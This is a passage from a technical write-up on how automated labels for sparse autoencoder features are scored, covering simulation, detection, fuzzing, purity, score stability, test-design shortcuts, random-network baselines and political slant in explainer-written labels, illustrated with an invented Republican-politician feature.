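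where $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages over all tokens in all texts. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score near 0 means that they are no better than chance. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged.

This example uses an invented feature, with invented activations, that fires only on Republican politicians. The sentence is "Romney thanked Warren for her vote", which refers to the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Each word counts as one token.

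| | Romney | thanked | Warren | for | her | vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "US politicians" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "Republican politicians" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 1.67, and the predictions average 3 for the first label and 1.5 for the second. Putting the differences from these averages into the formula gives

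$$r_{\text{US}} = \frac{42}{\sqrt{51.3 \times 108}} \approx 0.56, \qquad r_{\text{Rep}} = \frac{57}{\sqrt{51.3 \times 67.5}} \approx 0.97$$

The second label falls short of 1 mainly because the scorer missed the weak activation on "thanked".

Simulation separates the two labels here only because the sentence names a Democrat. Researchers usually run it on a mixture of the feature's strongest texts and random ones, and few of those may mention a Democrat. Suppose that the feature fires equally strongly on $K$ Republican names, and that the label "US politicians" also leads the scorer to predict activations on $m$ Democratic names. If the scorer gets everything else right and the texts are long, the correlation is approximately

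$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{K}{K+m}}$$

The broad label scores 0.99 with 50 Republican names and one Democratic name, but 0.71 with 50 of each. EleutherAI makes the same criticism in general terms, calling simulation biased towards recall.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argued for a simpler test of SAE feature labels. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. In detection, the scorer reads the label and five texts in random order, then answers 1 for each text that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. In fuzzing, double angle brackets mark some tokens in each text, and the scorer answers whether all the marked tokens fit the label.

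Both methods commonly use balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

In detection, $P$ is the number of activating texts, and $TP$ is the number of those that the scorer accepts. $N$ is the number of non-activating texts, and $TN$ is the number of those that it rejects. In fuzzing, $P$ counts the correctly marked texts and $N$ the incorrectly marked ones. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, however many texts of each kind there are. Some researchers use AUC instead, where guessing also gives 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues scored labels for features of Gemma 2 9B, the median was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels.

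Detection doesn't test where in the text the feature fires. This matters for feature 2899, which has one label about political ideologies and another about the word "more" before political descriptors. If the second label is right, the activating texts will contain phrases like "more liberal", which fit both labels, so both could score well on detection. Fuzzing would mark the word "more", and a strict scorer would then reject the label about ideologies.

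*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a feature whose activation positions help show what it responds to. One of its activating texts quotes a San Francisco Democrat named Leno, but the feature fires on the punctuation and the words "said in a statement". The explainer's label, which describes speech attribution and other structural elements, scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. If many of the feature's activating texts quoted politicians, a label about politicians could also score well on detection, but the marked words in fuzzing would count against it because they don't refer to politicians.

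How well fuzzing tests whether a label describes the right tokens depends on which texts contain the incorrect marks. EleutherAI's original version used only activating texts. It took seven texts from each of ten bands of activation strength, marking the right tokens in five and random other tokens in two. The scorers almost completely failed to recognise the wrong marks, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* takes ten activating texts from each of ten bands and adds 100 non-activating texts with random tokens marked. A scorer can reject many of these from their subject alone, so a high score is weaker evidence that the label describes the right tokens. The Kronecker study combined the two approaches. Half of its items were correctly marked, a quarter were activating texts with the wrong marks, and a quarter were non-activating texts with random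 marks.

Random marks also make party labels hard to test. Even if a non-activating text names a Democrat, the marks will seldom fall on the name, so the scorer will reject the text whether the label is "US politicians" or "Republican politicians". Fuzzing can distinguish these labels only if someone deliberately marks the Democratic names, such as "Warren" in the sentence about Romney.

### Two labels for a Republican feature

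The same invented feature shows how much detection depends on the non-activating texts, known as negatives. The test uses 50 activating texts, each about a Republican politician, and 50 negatives drawn at random from a general corpus. One negative mentions a Democrat, and the rest are unrelated to politicians. In this example, the scorer knows every politician's party and makes no mistakes.

With the label "US politicians", the scorer accepts all 50 activating texts. It also accepts the negative about the Democrat and rejects the other 49:

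$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{50}{50} + \frac{49}{50}\right) = 0.99$$

With the label "Republican politicians", the scorer accepts all the activating texts and rejects all the negatives, for a score of 1.00. Only the second label is right, but the scores are almost the same. One mistake by a less reliable scorer would remove the difference.

Now replace the negatives with 50 texts about Democratic politicians. With "US politicians", the scorer wrongly accepts every one of them:

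$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{50}{50} + \frac{0}{50}\right) = 0.50$$

"Republican politicians" still scores 1.00, but the broad label falls from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, even though the feature and the labels are unchanged. The choice of negatives therefore determines whether detection scores separate a partisan label from one that is only political.

A third label, "Republican senators", shows that random negatives do not affect the scores of all faulty labels in the same way. If 20 of the 50 activating texts are about senators, the scorer accepts only those 20, and the label scores 0.70 with either set of negatives.

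| Negatives | "US politicians" | "Republican politicians" | "Republican senators" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random texts, one about a Democrat | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 50 texts about Democrats | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Random negatives lowered the score of the narrow label, "Republican senators", by 30 points and that of the broad label, "US politicians", by one point. Anyone who used these scores to choose a label would pick "US politicians", which leaves out the party.

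The random sample in this example was also fairly lucky. If 2 percent of non-activating texts mention a Democrat, 36 percent of random samples of 50 will include none of them, and "US politicians" will score 1.00 on those samples as well. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used only ten random negatives, and 82 percent of samples that size will include none.

A label can also score 0.99 and be useless for search. Suppose that in every 1,000 texts, the feature fires on five and another 20 mention only Democrats. Someone using the label "US politicians" would expect the feature to fire on all 25 and would be wrong about 20. Balanced accuracy stays high because the test contains as many activating texts as negatives, while activating texts are rare in the corpus.

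### Hard negatives

Texts about Democrats are hard negatives for this feature because they are close in subject to the label, but the feature does not fire on them. EleutherAI suggested finding such texts through neighbouring features, which have similar directions in the model's activity. A text can serve as a hard negative if the neighbour fires on it and the original feature does not.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on a random sample of 100 active features from each of eight models. A Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them by detection. The average AUC for standard SAEs ranged across models from 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with hard negatives. The average also fell for every model when Qwen and Mistral swapped roles.

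Hard negatives also nearly eliminated the gap between models. Labels for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.83 with random negatives, against 0.75 for GPT-2, but both scored about 0.68 with hard negatives. The features tested weren't political, so these results don't show how far scores for party labels would fall. They suggest that many labels describe a feature's general subject better than its limits.

A newer method searches by meaning instead. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for its delphi library, describes how a small model turns each text into a vector, and the program then picks the non-activating texts whose vectors are closest to those of activating ones. This option is off by default. When it is on, delphi also shows the explainer some of the non-activating texts, so that its label can account for what the feature ignores.

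Neither method guarantees the right hard negatives for a political label. The texts closest to those about Republican senators might be about Senate procedure rather than Democratic senators. A set that contains only texts about Democrats would test only the distinction between the two American parties. The two labels for feature 100228 differ mainly in whether they include conservatives in general, so testing them requires texts about conservative politicians in other countries. If the feature fires on those texts, they count as activating texts and the narrower label scores lower, but if it doesn't, they are hard negatives and the broader label scores lower.

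Hard negatives also make scorer errors more likely. The scorer may not be able to identify a little-known state legislator's party from a short passage. If it wrongly accepts ten of the 50 Democrats, the correct label "Republican politicians" scores 0.90 instead of 1.00. Using well-known politicians, or passages long enough to mention the party, would reduce these errors.

### Purity and the FADE measures

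Detection tests whether a feature fires on texts that match its label. Purity starts from the activations instead, checking whether the texts on which the feature fires most strongly contain the concept in the label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposed purity as one of four measures for comparing a feature with its description.

To compute purity, a language model rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the texts rated 1, rank the rest by the feature's activation and calculate the average precision:

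$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

For each activation threshold $j$, from highest to lowest, $p_j$ is the share of texts at or above the threshold that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all texts containing the concept that are at or above the threshold.

For the invented Republican feature, take 50 activating texts, 50 about Democrats and 50 on unrelated subjects. The label "Republican politicians" has a purity of 1.00. For "US politicians", the activating texts make up half of those that contain the concept, with a precision of 1. The other half, about Democrats, enter only at the lowest threshold, where 100 of all 150 texts contain the concept:

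$$\mathrm{AP} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \frac{100}{150} \approx 0.83$$

Without the unrelated texts, every text would mention a US politician, so the label's purity would be 1.00. Measuring purity therefore requires both hard negatives and unrelated texts, although detection separated these two labels best with hard negatives alone.

Two of the other measures, clarity and responsiveness, share a formula:

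$$G = \left|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Here $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a randomly chosen text with the concept, and $a_n$ its activation on one without it. Responsiveness uses the same rated texts as purity. To measure clarity, the researchers have a language model write new texts from the label and compare them with random natural ones. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because texts written from the label did not activate the feature well.

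Clarity can show that a political label is too broad without anyone having to choose hard negatives. If a feature that activates only on Republicans were labelled "US politicians", a model asked to write about US politicians would probably include Democrats, and the feature would not activate on those texts. But this depends on the model writing a varied set. EleutherAI warned that a generator may miss some of the cases a label covers, and if the model happened to write only about Republicans, the label would look correct.

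The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the model's output. Researchers vary the feature's strength while the model writes, and a second model checks how often the concept appears. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation, using existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was lower. A high simulation score is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds only to the concept in its description.

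### What the methods cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 texts, using prices at the time and assuming no savings from reusing repeated instructions.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
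| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation makes all its predictions in one pass, but it requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models do not provide these, so researchers who use such models have to pay for the token-by-token version.

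Even detection would cost about 770 dollars with Llama for a dictionary of 131,072 features, roughly 30 times the cost of writing the labels. Using hard negatives adds a search but does not increase the number of texts the scorer reads. Purity should cost about as much as detection for the same number of texts, since it also takes one judgement per text. Clarity requires additional texts, and faithfulness requires repeated runs of the model under study.

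Embedding scoring is much cheaper, at about 50 dollars per 100,000 features. A small model turns the label and the texts into vectors, and the score reflects whether texts that activate the feature are closer to the label than texts that don't. It may work poorly for party labels, because texts about Republicans and Democrats share so much vocabulary that their vectors are probably similar.

### Agreement between the methods and with people

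Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels for features of Gemma 2 9B with all three methods, then compared the scores using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the labels in the same order. Fuzzing correlated well with simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73), but detection and simulation correlated less (0.44). This makes sense, because simulation and fuzzing both depend on which tokens activate the feature, while detection depends only on the text as a whole.

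The scores can diverge widely for a single feature. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but the label included too little about context for it to identify the right texts. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could not tell which parts of an address activated the feature. A political label such as "election coverage" could have either problem.

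The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 texts, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the activations. Fuzzing had the highest correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Embedding scoring reached only 0.32. But the ratings have the same weakness as random negatives. Someone who judges the label "US politicians" against several texts about Republicans, one at a time, could reasonably give it the top rating each time, so agreement with people does not show that a method can detect a label that is too broad.

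Later researchers have tried to judge features without any label. In intruder detection, a person or a language model looks for the one text in a group on which the feature does not fire. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between the results from people and from language models. The human results correlated with fuzzing at 0.69 and with detection at 0.50. Intruder detection can show that a feature has a recognisable pattern, but not that its label describes the pattern correctly. Other work has found that label scores vary with arbitrary choices in the pipeline, and Chen's study found that simple rules can pass many fuzzing tests without using the label.

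Better tools for writing labels have not clearly raised the scores either. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes a language model agent that could form hypotheses about a feature, test them and revise its label. Its labels only matched delphi's scores, and human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored worse than both. The experts may have written worse labels, but EleutherAI had earlier suggested that people do not always write labels to maximise detection and fuzzing scores, and that the labels they consider good may need a different test. In the example with random negatives, an expert who added "Republican" to the label "US politicians" would gain one point, but would lose more than that if the scorer failed to recognise the party of just two politicians in the activating texts.

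## How far the scores can be trusted

If one label scores 0.74 on detection and another scores 0.69, the gap matters only if it would appear again in a second test, which might use different example texts, a different corpus or a different explainer. If such changes move the scores by more than the gap, the scores can't show which label is better.

### Repeating the test

The researchers behind *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much the scores move. They used SAEs for two language models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual chat model. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, changing one part of the pipeline at a time:

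- the corpus, which was the Pile, the web text collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the random draw of activating examples, repeated five times, with ten of the feature's 100 strongest texts in each draw and a new label written from them
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each original

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

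$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's scores across repeated tests. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the ICC is 0.5, and half of the variance in any one test's scores is noise. The researchers follow a convention that treats values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for the same feature agree no better than scores for different features.

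In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

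Detection scores were consistent when the explainer or the wording changed, but much less so when the pipeline drew new examples. On Pythia-160M, the scores in a single draw had a standard deviation of about 0.056. Given an intraclass correlation of 0.18, this reflects noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 and real differences between features with a standard deviation of about 0.024. Each test used only ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05 and could account for a gap of that size between two labels.

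The low ICC partly reflects how similar the features were. If some labels had been excellent and others useless, the same amount of noise would have given a higher value. Noise also shrinks with repetition. A standard formula gives the ICC of an average over $m$ independent draws:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

To reach 0.75, detection would need 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B. The usual practice is one.

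The ranking of features was no more stable. For detection, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw and the ten from another overlapped 2.1 times as much as chance on Pythia-160M, and no more than chance on Apertus-8B. On both models, two such lists shared less than one feature on average. Ties probably contributed, since scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features get the same score. Anyone who picks the ten best-labelled features from a single test would mostly get different ones the next time.

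Simulation scores varied much more. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while detection stayed at 0.65. The researchers concluded that the texts used for scoring caused the variation, not the label. Some of the variation may come from how this experiment was set up. The average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the five draws ranked in the same order for both language models. Scores for unrelated features in two different models should not rise and fall together, so the draws probably differed systematically.

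Fuzzing did badly in almost every comparison, and the researchers advise against relying on it alone. However, their fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. The new experiment put its wrong marks inside activating texts, and EleutherAI's scorers had also failed that version of the task. When a scorer is close to guessing, its results vary mostly by chance, so repeated tests are unlikely to agree. These results therefore don't show that an easier form of fuzzing would be equally unstable.

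Differences in scores between corpora are harder to interpret because they can reflect real differences in the text. A feature may respond to something common in web text but absent from computer code, and its scores should then differ. The researchers acknowledge this, but add that it can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. With simulation scoring, the top ten features on those two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict.

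Two of their examples show that the corpus affects the label as well as the score. One feature got a label about products and services from the Pile and a label about "disclosures, revelations, or directives" from Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Another got a label about bacteria and infection from the Pile and one about computer viruses from GitHub, but the scores were both high, at 0.87 and 0.79. The second case is more worrying for users, because each label scores well on its own corpus and neither score shows that the label is too narrow for other text.

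Gemini Flash did all the scoring in these experiments, so they do not show how a different scorer would change the results. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, tested this by scoring labels with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. GPT-5-mini also matched human verdicts 97.3 percent of the time. Both scorers come from the same company, so they may share mistakes, but the choice of scorer seems to have mattered less here than the choice of texts did in the other study.

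### Passing the test without the label

A perfectly repeatable score can still be a poor measure of the label if the test gives away the answers in some other way. Chen looked for such giveaways in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia has stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. The scorers in these 1,001 runs, nearly all of them Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. For comparison, Chen tested a rule that uses neither the label nor the text and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, and it reached 0.979.

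In Neuronpedia's test, whether the ninth token is marked usually shows whether a text activates the feature. The pipeline cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3 percent of these texts. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the peak, which almost always includes the ninth. Non-activating texts have no peak, so the pipeline marks random tokens instead. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same few places in every text and almost never on the ninth token.

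The number of marks also helps distinguish activating from non-activating texts. Non-activating texts have 3.6 marks on average, and activating texts have 1.9. This is because the pipeline counts all active tokens when it decides how many to mark in a non-activating text, including weakly active ones that it leaves unmarked in activating texts. A rule that uses only the number of marks reached 0.969.

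Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had been running. With a different seed, the marks in the non-activating texts would be elsewhere. If 3.6 marks fall at random on 17 tokens, the middle one gets a mark about 21 percent of the time, so the rule would wrongly accept about a fifth of the non-activating texts and could score at most

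$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.79) \approx 0.89$$

Chen's own calculation for random placement gives 0.880, which is still above the scorers' average. But the rule would then beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant majority. The counting rule's result is more secure because it doesn't depend on the seed.

Similar rules work on other tests. The scores for fuzzing in this table are balanced accuracies, and those for simulation are correlations.

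| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | Is the middle token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 Small | How many marks are there? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | How many marks are there? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Is the text among the first five? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

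The Gemma result covers only 12 features. The rule in the last row works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest texts first. In delphi, non-activating texts always have a mark in the same position, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. Chen also found that 10 of delphi's 50 activating test examples come from the set it shows to the explainer, so the label is partly tested on the texts used to write it.

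None of this proves that the scorers used these shortcuts. GPT-4, for example, never had access to the order of OpenAI's files. For three fuzzing scorers on 50 features, Chen examined the few texts in which the presence or absence of a middle mark suggests the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts without a middle mark and rejected all 5 non-activating texts with one. A scorer that relied on the middle mark would have done the opposite. This is thin evidence, with only 16 texts per scorer, and it doesn't show whether the scorers used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

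The giveaways therefore make the scores hard to interpret, but they don't mean that any particular label is wrong. They also may not change which features rank highest. Chen scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored texts to 0.331 on longer passages cut at random points, where the peak could be anywhere, but the features ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73).

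There are two ways to make such scores easier to interpret. One is to redesign the test. Chen shows that the balanced accuracy of any rule that reads only the marks is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the pattern of marks differs between activating and non-activating texts. It is 0 if the patterns have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. A pipeline that copied its marks for non-activating texts from randomly chosen activating ones would bring TV to 0 and leave every such rule at 0.5. Chen did not build this version of the test.

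The other way is to report comparison scores. Let $s$ be the score with the real label and $r$ the score of the best rule that ignores the label, on the same texts. Let $c$ be the score that the same scorer gets with shuffled labels, meaning that each feature is tested with a label belonging to another. Chen counts a score as evidence about the label only if

$$s > r \quad \text{and} \quad c \le r$$

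Neuronpedia's GPT-2 runs fail this test, because $s$ was 0.838 and $r$ was 0.979. Jev passes it on the passages cut at random points, where $s$ was 0.331, $r$ was 0.015 for the best fixed position, and $c$ was 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B also did far better with the real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

Both comparisons are needed. The rule shows how much of the answer can be guessed from clues in the test, even if the scorer doesn't use them. Shuffling shows how well the scorer does without the right label, including by using clues nobody thought to look for. But ordinary shuffling is too easy a test for a political label, because a feature for Republican politicians will usually get a label about something like cooking or punctuation. Shuffling only among political labels would be a harder test, since this feature would get a label such as "US politicians" or "election coverage".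 If the score hardly drops, the original score is evidence that the feature is about politics, but not that it is specific to Republicans.

### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores require a language model that has learned anything. They made three versions with random weights of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the first they randomised all the weights, for the second they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest, and for the third they used the model from before training. They trained SAEs on all of these models, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the labels and to score them.

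For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector was clearly different, with scores close to chance.

That control suggests that the high scores come from features that respond to single words, which are easy to label. A network with random weights still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so its activations keep some trace of the word, and an SAE can turn that trace into a feature. In the random versions of the largest model, one feature fired on "small" and another on "tasks". A third fired on "Christian", both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Its label mentioned religion, although the untrained network had learned nothing about religion.

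Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and rises as its activity spreads across more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it tended to stay low. Unlike the random versions, the largest trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, a difference that the average score did not show.

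Scores do sometimes separate trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues had found this earlier, though their model had a single layer. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them in trained models.

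*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar effect from randomness in the SAE itself. It froze parts of its SAEs at random values, so that training could not adjust them. In a sample of 200 features from each SAE, labels for the partly frozen SAEs scored nearly as well as labels for the fully trained ones.

One response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and checked whether each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Stable features, which nearly always reappeared, had higher detection scores than unstable ones, which almost never did, and 4.5 times as many stable features had perfect scores. The word "substring"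 appeared in 38.9 percent of labels for unstable features and 11.3 percent for stable ones.

A political feature that reappears in most SAEs is therefore less likely to be an accident of training or a fragment of a word, but its label could still name the wrong party. A feature that does not reappear may also matter. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match in a second SAE.

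A label for a feature of a random network can be accurate, as "the word 'small'" is for a feature that fires on "small". The results from random networks show only that a good score is not evidence that the model has a concept behind the word. An SAE trained on a random network could well contain a feature for the token "Republican", and the label "references to Republicans" would score highly. A feature in a trained model that tracks the party even when the text never names it would fit the same label and score. Only the trained model's feature would help someone find partisan content that avoids the party's name.

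### Partisan labels and the choice of corpus

None of these studies singled out political features, so their bearing on partisan labels is an inference. The noise in detection gives a rough idea of how little a good score on general web text can prove. Take the invented feature for Republican politicians and a test with ten activating texts and ten random ones, of which 2 percent on average mention a Democrat. The label "US politicians" would be expected to score 0.99 and "Republican politicians" 1.00. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, as it did for detection on Pythia-160M, and roughly follows a normal distribution, then a score of 1.00 is more likely under the correct label by a factor of only

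$$\exp\left(\frac{0.01^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right) \approx 1.02$$

Someone who thought the two labels equally likely before the test should be about 50.5 percent confident in the correct one afterwards. Repeating the test with the same kind of texts raises that confidence very slowly, because the expected gap is so small. If texts about Democrats replaced the random ones, the gap would be ten times the noise, and one test would normally be enough to identify the correct label.

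The corpus probably matters more for political features than for most others, because the meaning of political words depends on who is writing, where and when. "Liberal" usually refers to the left in American news, but in Australia the Liberal Party is the main centre-right party. A feature that fires on the word in both senses could get the label "left-wing politics" from an American corpus and "centre-right politics" from an Australian one, much as the feature discussed earlier looked like bacteria in web text and computer viruses in code. Each label could score well on the corpus it came from.

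The dates of the test texts matter in a similar way. A test limited to tweets from 2021 and 2022 could not show which of Tam's two descriptions of feature 9036 is more accurate, rhetoric against Biden or rhetoric against the administration in general, because both would fit almost the same tweets.

A label about ideology can seem accurate for a feature that responds only to wording if outlets with different politics use different words. In a corpus of recent news and commentary, for example, "illegal aliens" may appear mainly in conservative outlets, so the label "right-wing commentary on immigration" could score well for a feature that fires only on that phrase. Court opinions and older news reports also use the phrase, often without any such slant, so adding them to the test would expose the mistake.

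When a score does differ between corpora, the difference may still be noise. To find out, a researcher can keep the label fixed and score it on several random draws from each corpus. With five draws per corpus and noise of 0.05 per draw, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 0.03$$

A gap of 0.03 between the scores on American and British news would then mean little, but a gap of 0.15 would be a good reason to read the British texts on which the label failed. Those texts may show that the feature tracks something broader than an American party, or that the scorer fails to recognize British politicians.

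## Labels that carry the political framing of the model that wrote them

Neuronpedia has three labels for feature 7648 in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. One is about political leaders in general, another is about conservative politics, and the third includes the term "far-right". For feature 10952 in layer 31, Neuronpedia has two labels about Donald Trump, and only one mentions corruption.

| Feature | Label | Explainer | Method |
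|---|---|---|---|
| 7648 | "references to political leaders and their actions or policies" | gpt-4o-mini | oai_token-act-pair |
| 7648 | "conservative viewpoints and right-leaning politics" | gemini-2.0-flash | np_acts-logits-general |
| 7648 | "far-right Heritage Foundation" | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | np_acts-logits-general |
| 10952 | "references to Donald Trump and his actions or controversies" | gpt-4o-mini | oai_token-act-pair |
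| 10952 | References to Trump and "allegations of corruption, misconduct, or illegal activity involving him and his associates" | claude-4-5-haiku | oai_token-act-pair |

All ten tokens that feature 7648 promotes most are forms of "conservative", including "konserv", the start of the German word. They fit the gemini-2.0-flash label best, but that explainer received the list of promoted tokens and gpt-4o-mini did not. This may be why the gpt-4o-mini label doesn't mention a political side, so its difference from the other two can't be attributed to the model alone. The two Gemini explainers used the same method. The promoted tokens don't suggest extremism, and mentions of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, can hardly explain a feature that fires on about one token in 190. The other Gemini label may mean that the think tank is far-right, or it may just join two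 phrases from the examples.

The labels for feature 10952 were produced by the same method but with different explainers. The feature's promoted tokens are all forms of "Trump" and "Donald", including Arabic and Chinese spellings, and none relates to corruption or crime. Promoted tokens alone don't prove the longer label wrong. But if the feature fires on Trump in any context, the allegations in that label are framing, meaning wording that adds a political judgement or viewpoint not needed to describe when the feature fires.

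### Three possible sources of a loaded label

The allegations in the label for feature 10952 could have come from the feature, the texts or the explainer. The feature might fire more on accusations against Trump than on other text about him. Or it might fire on text about Trump in general, and the examples happened to be about accusations. This is plausible because the Pile dates from 2020, and news about Trump from the preceding years included the Russia investigation and the first impeachment. Or the examples might have been mixed, and the explainer picked out the accusations, or added them because its own training data often linked them with Trump.

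Published labels can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each label comes from a single combination of feature, texts and explainer. The two labels for feature 10952 differ even though both explainers probably worked from the same stored examples, which suggests that the explainer made a difference. But each label seems to come from a single run, and a second run of gpt-4o-mini might have produced a label that included corruption. Agreement between explainers wouldn't rule out slant, because they could share it.

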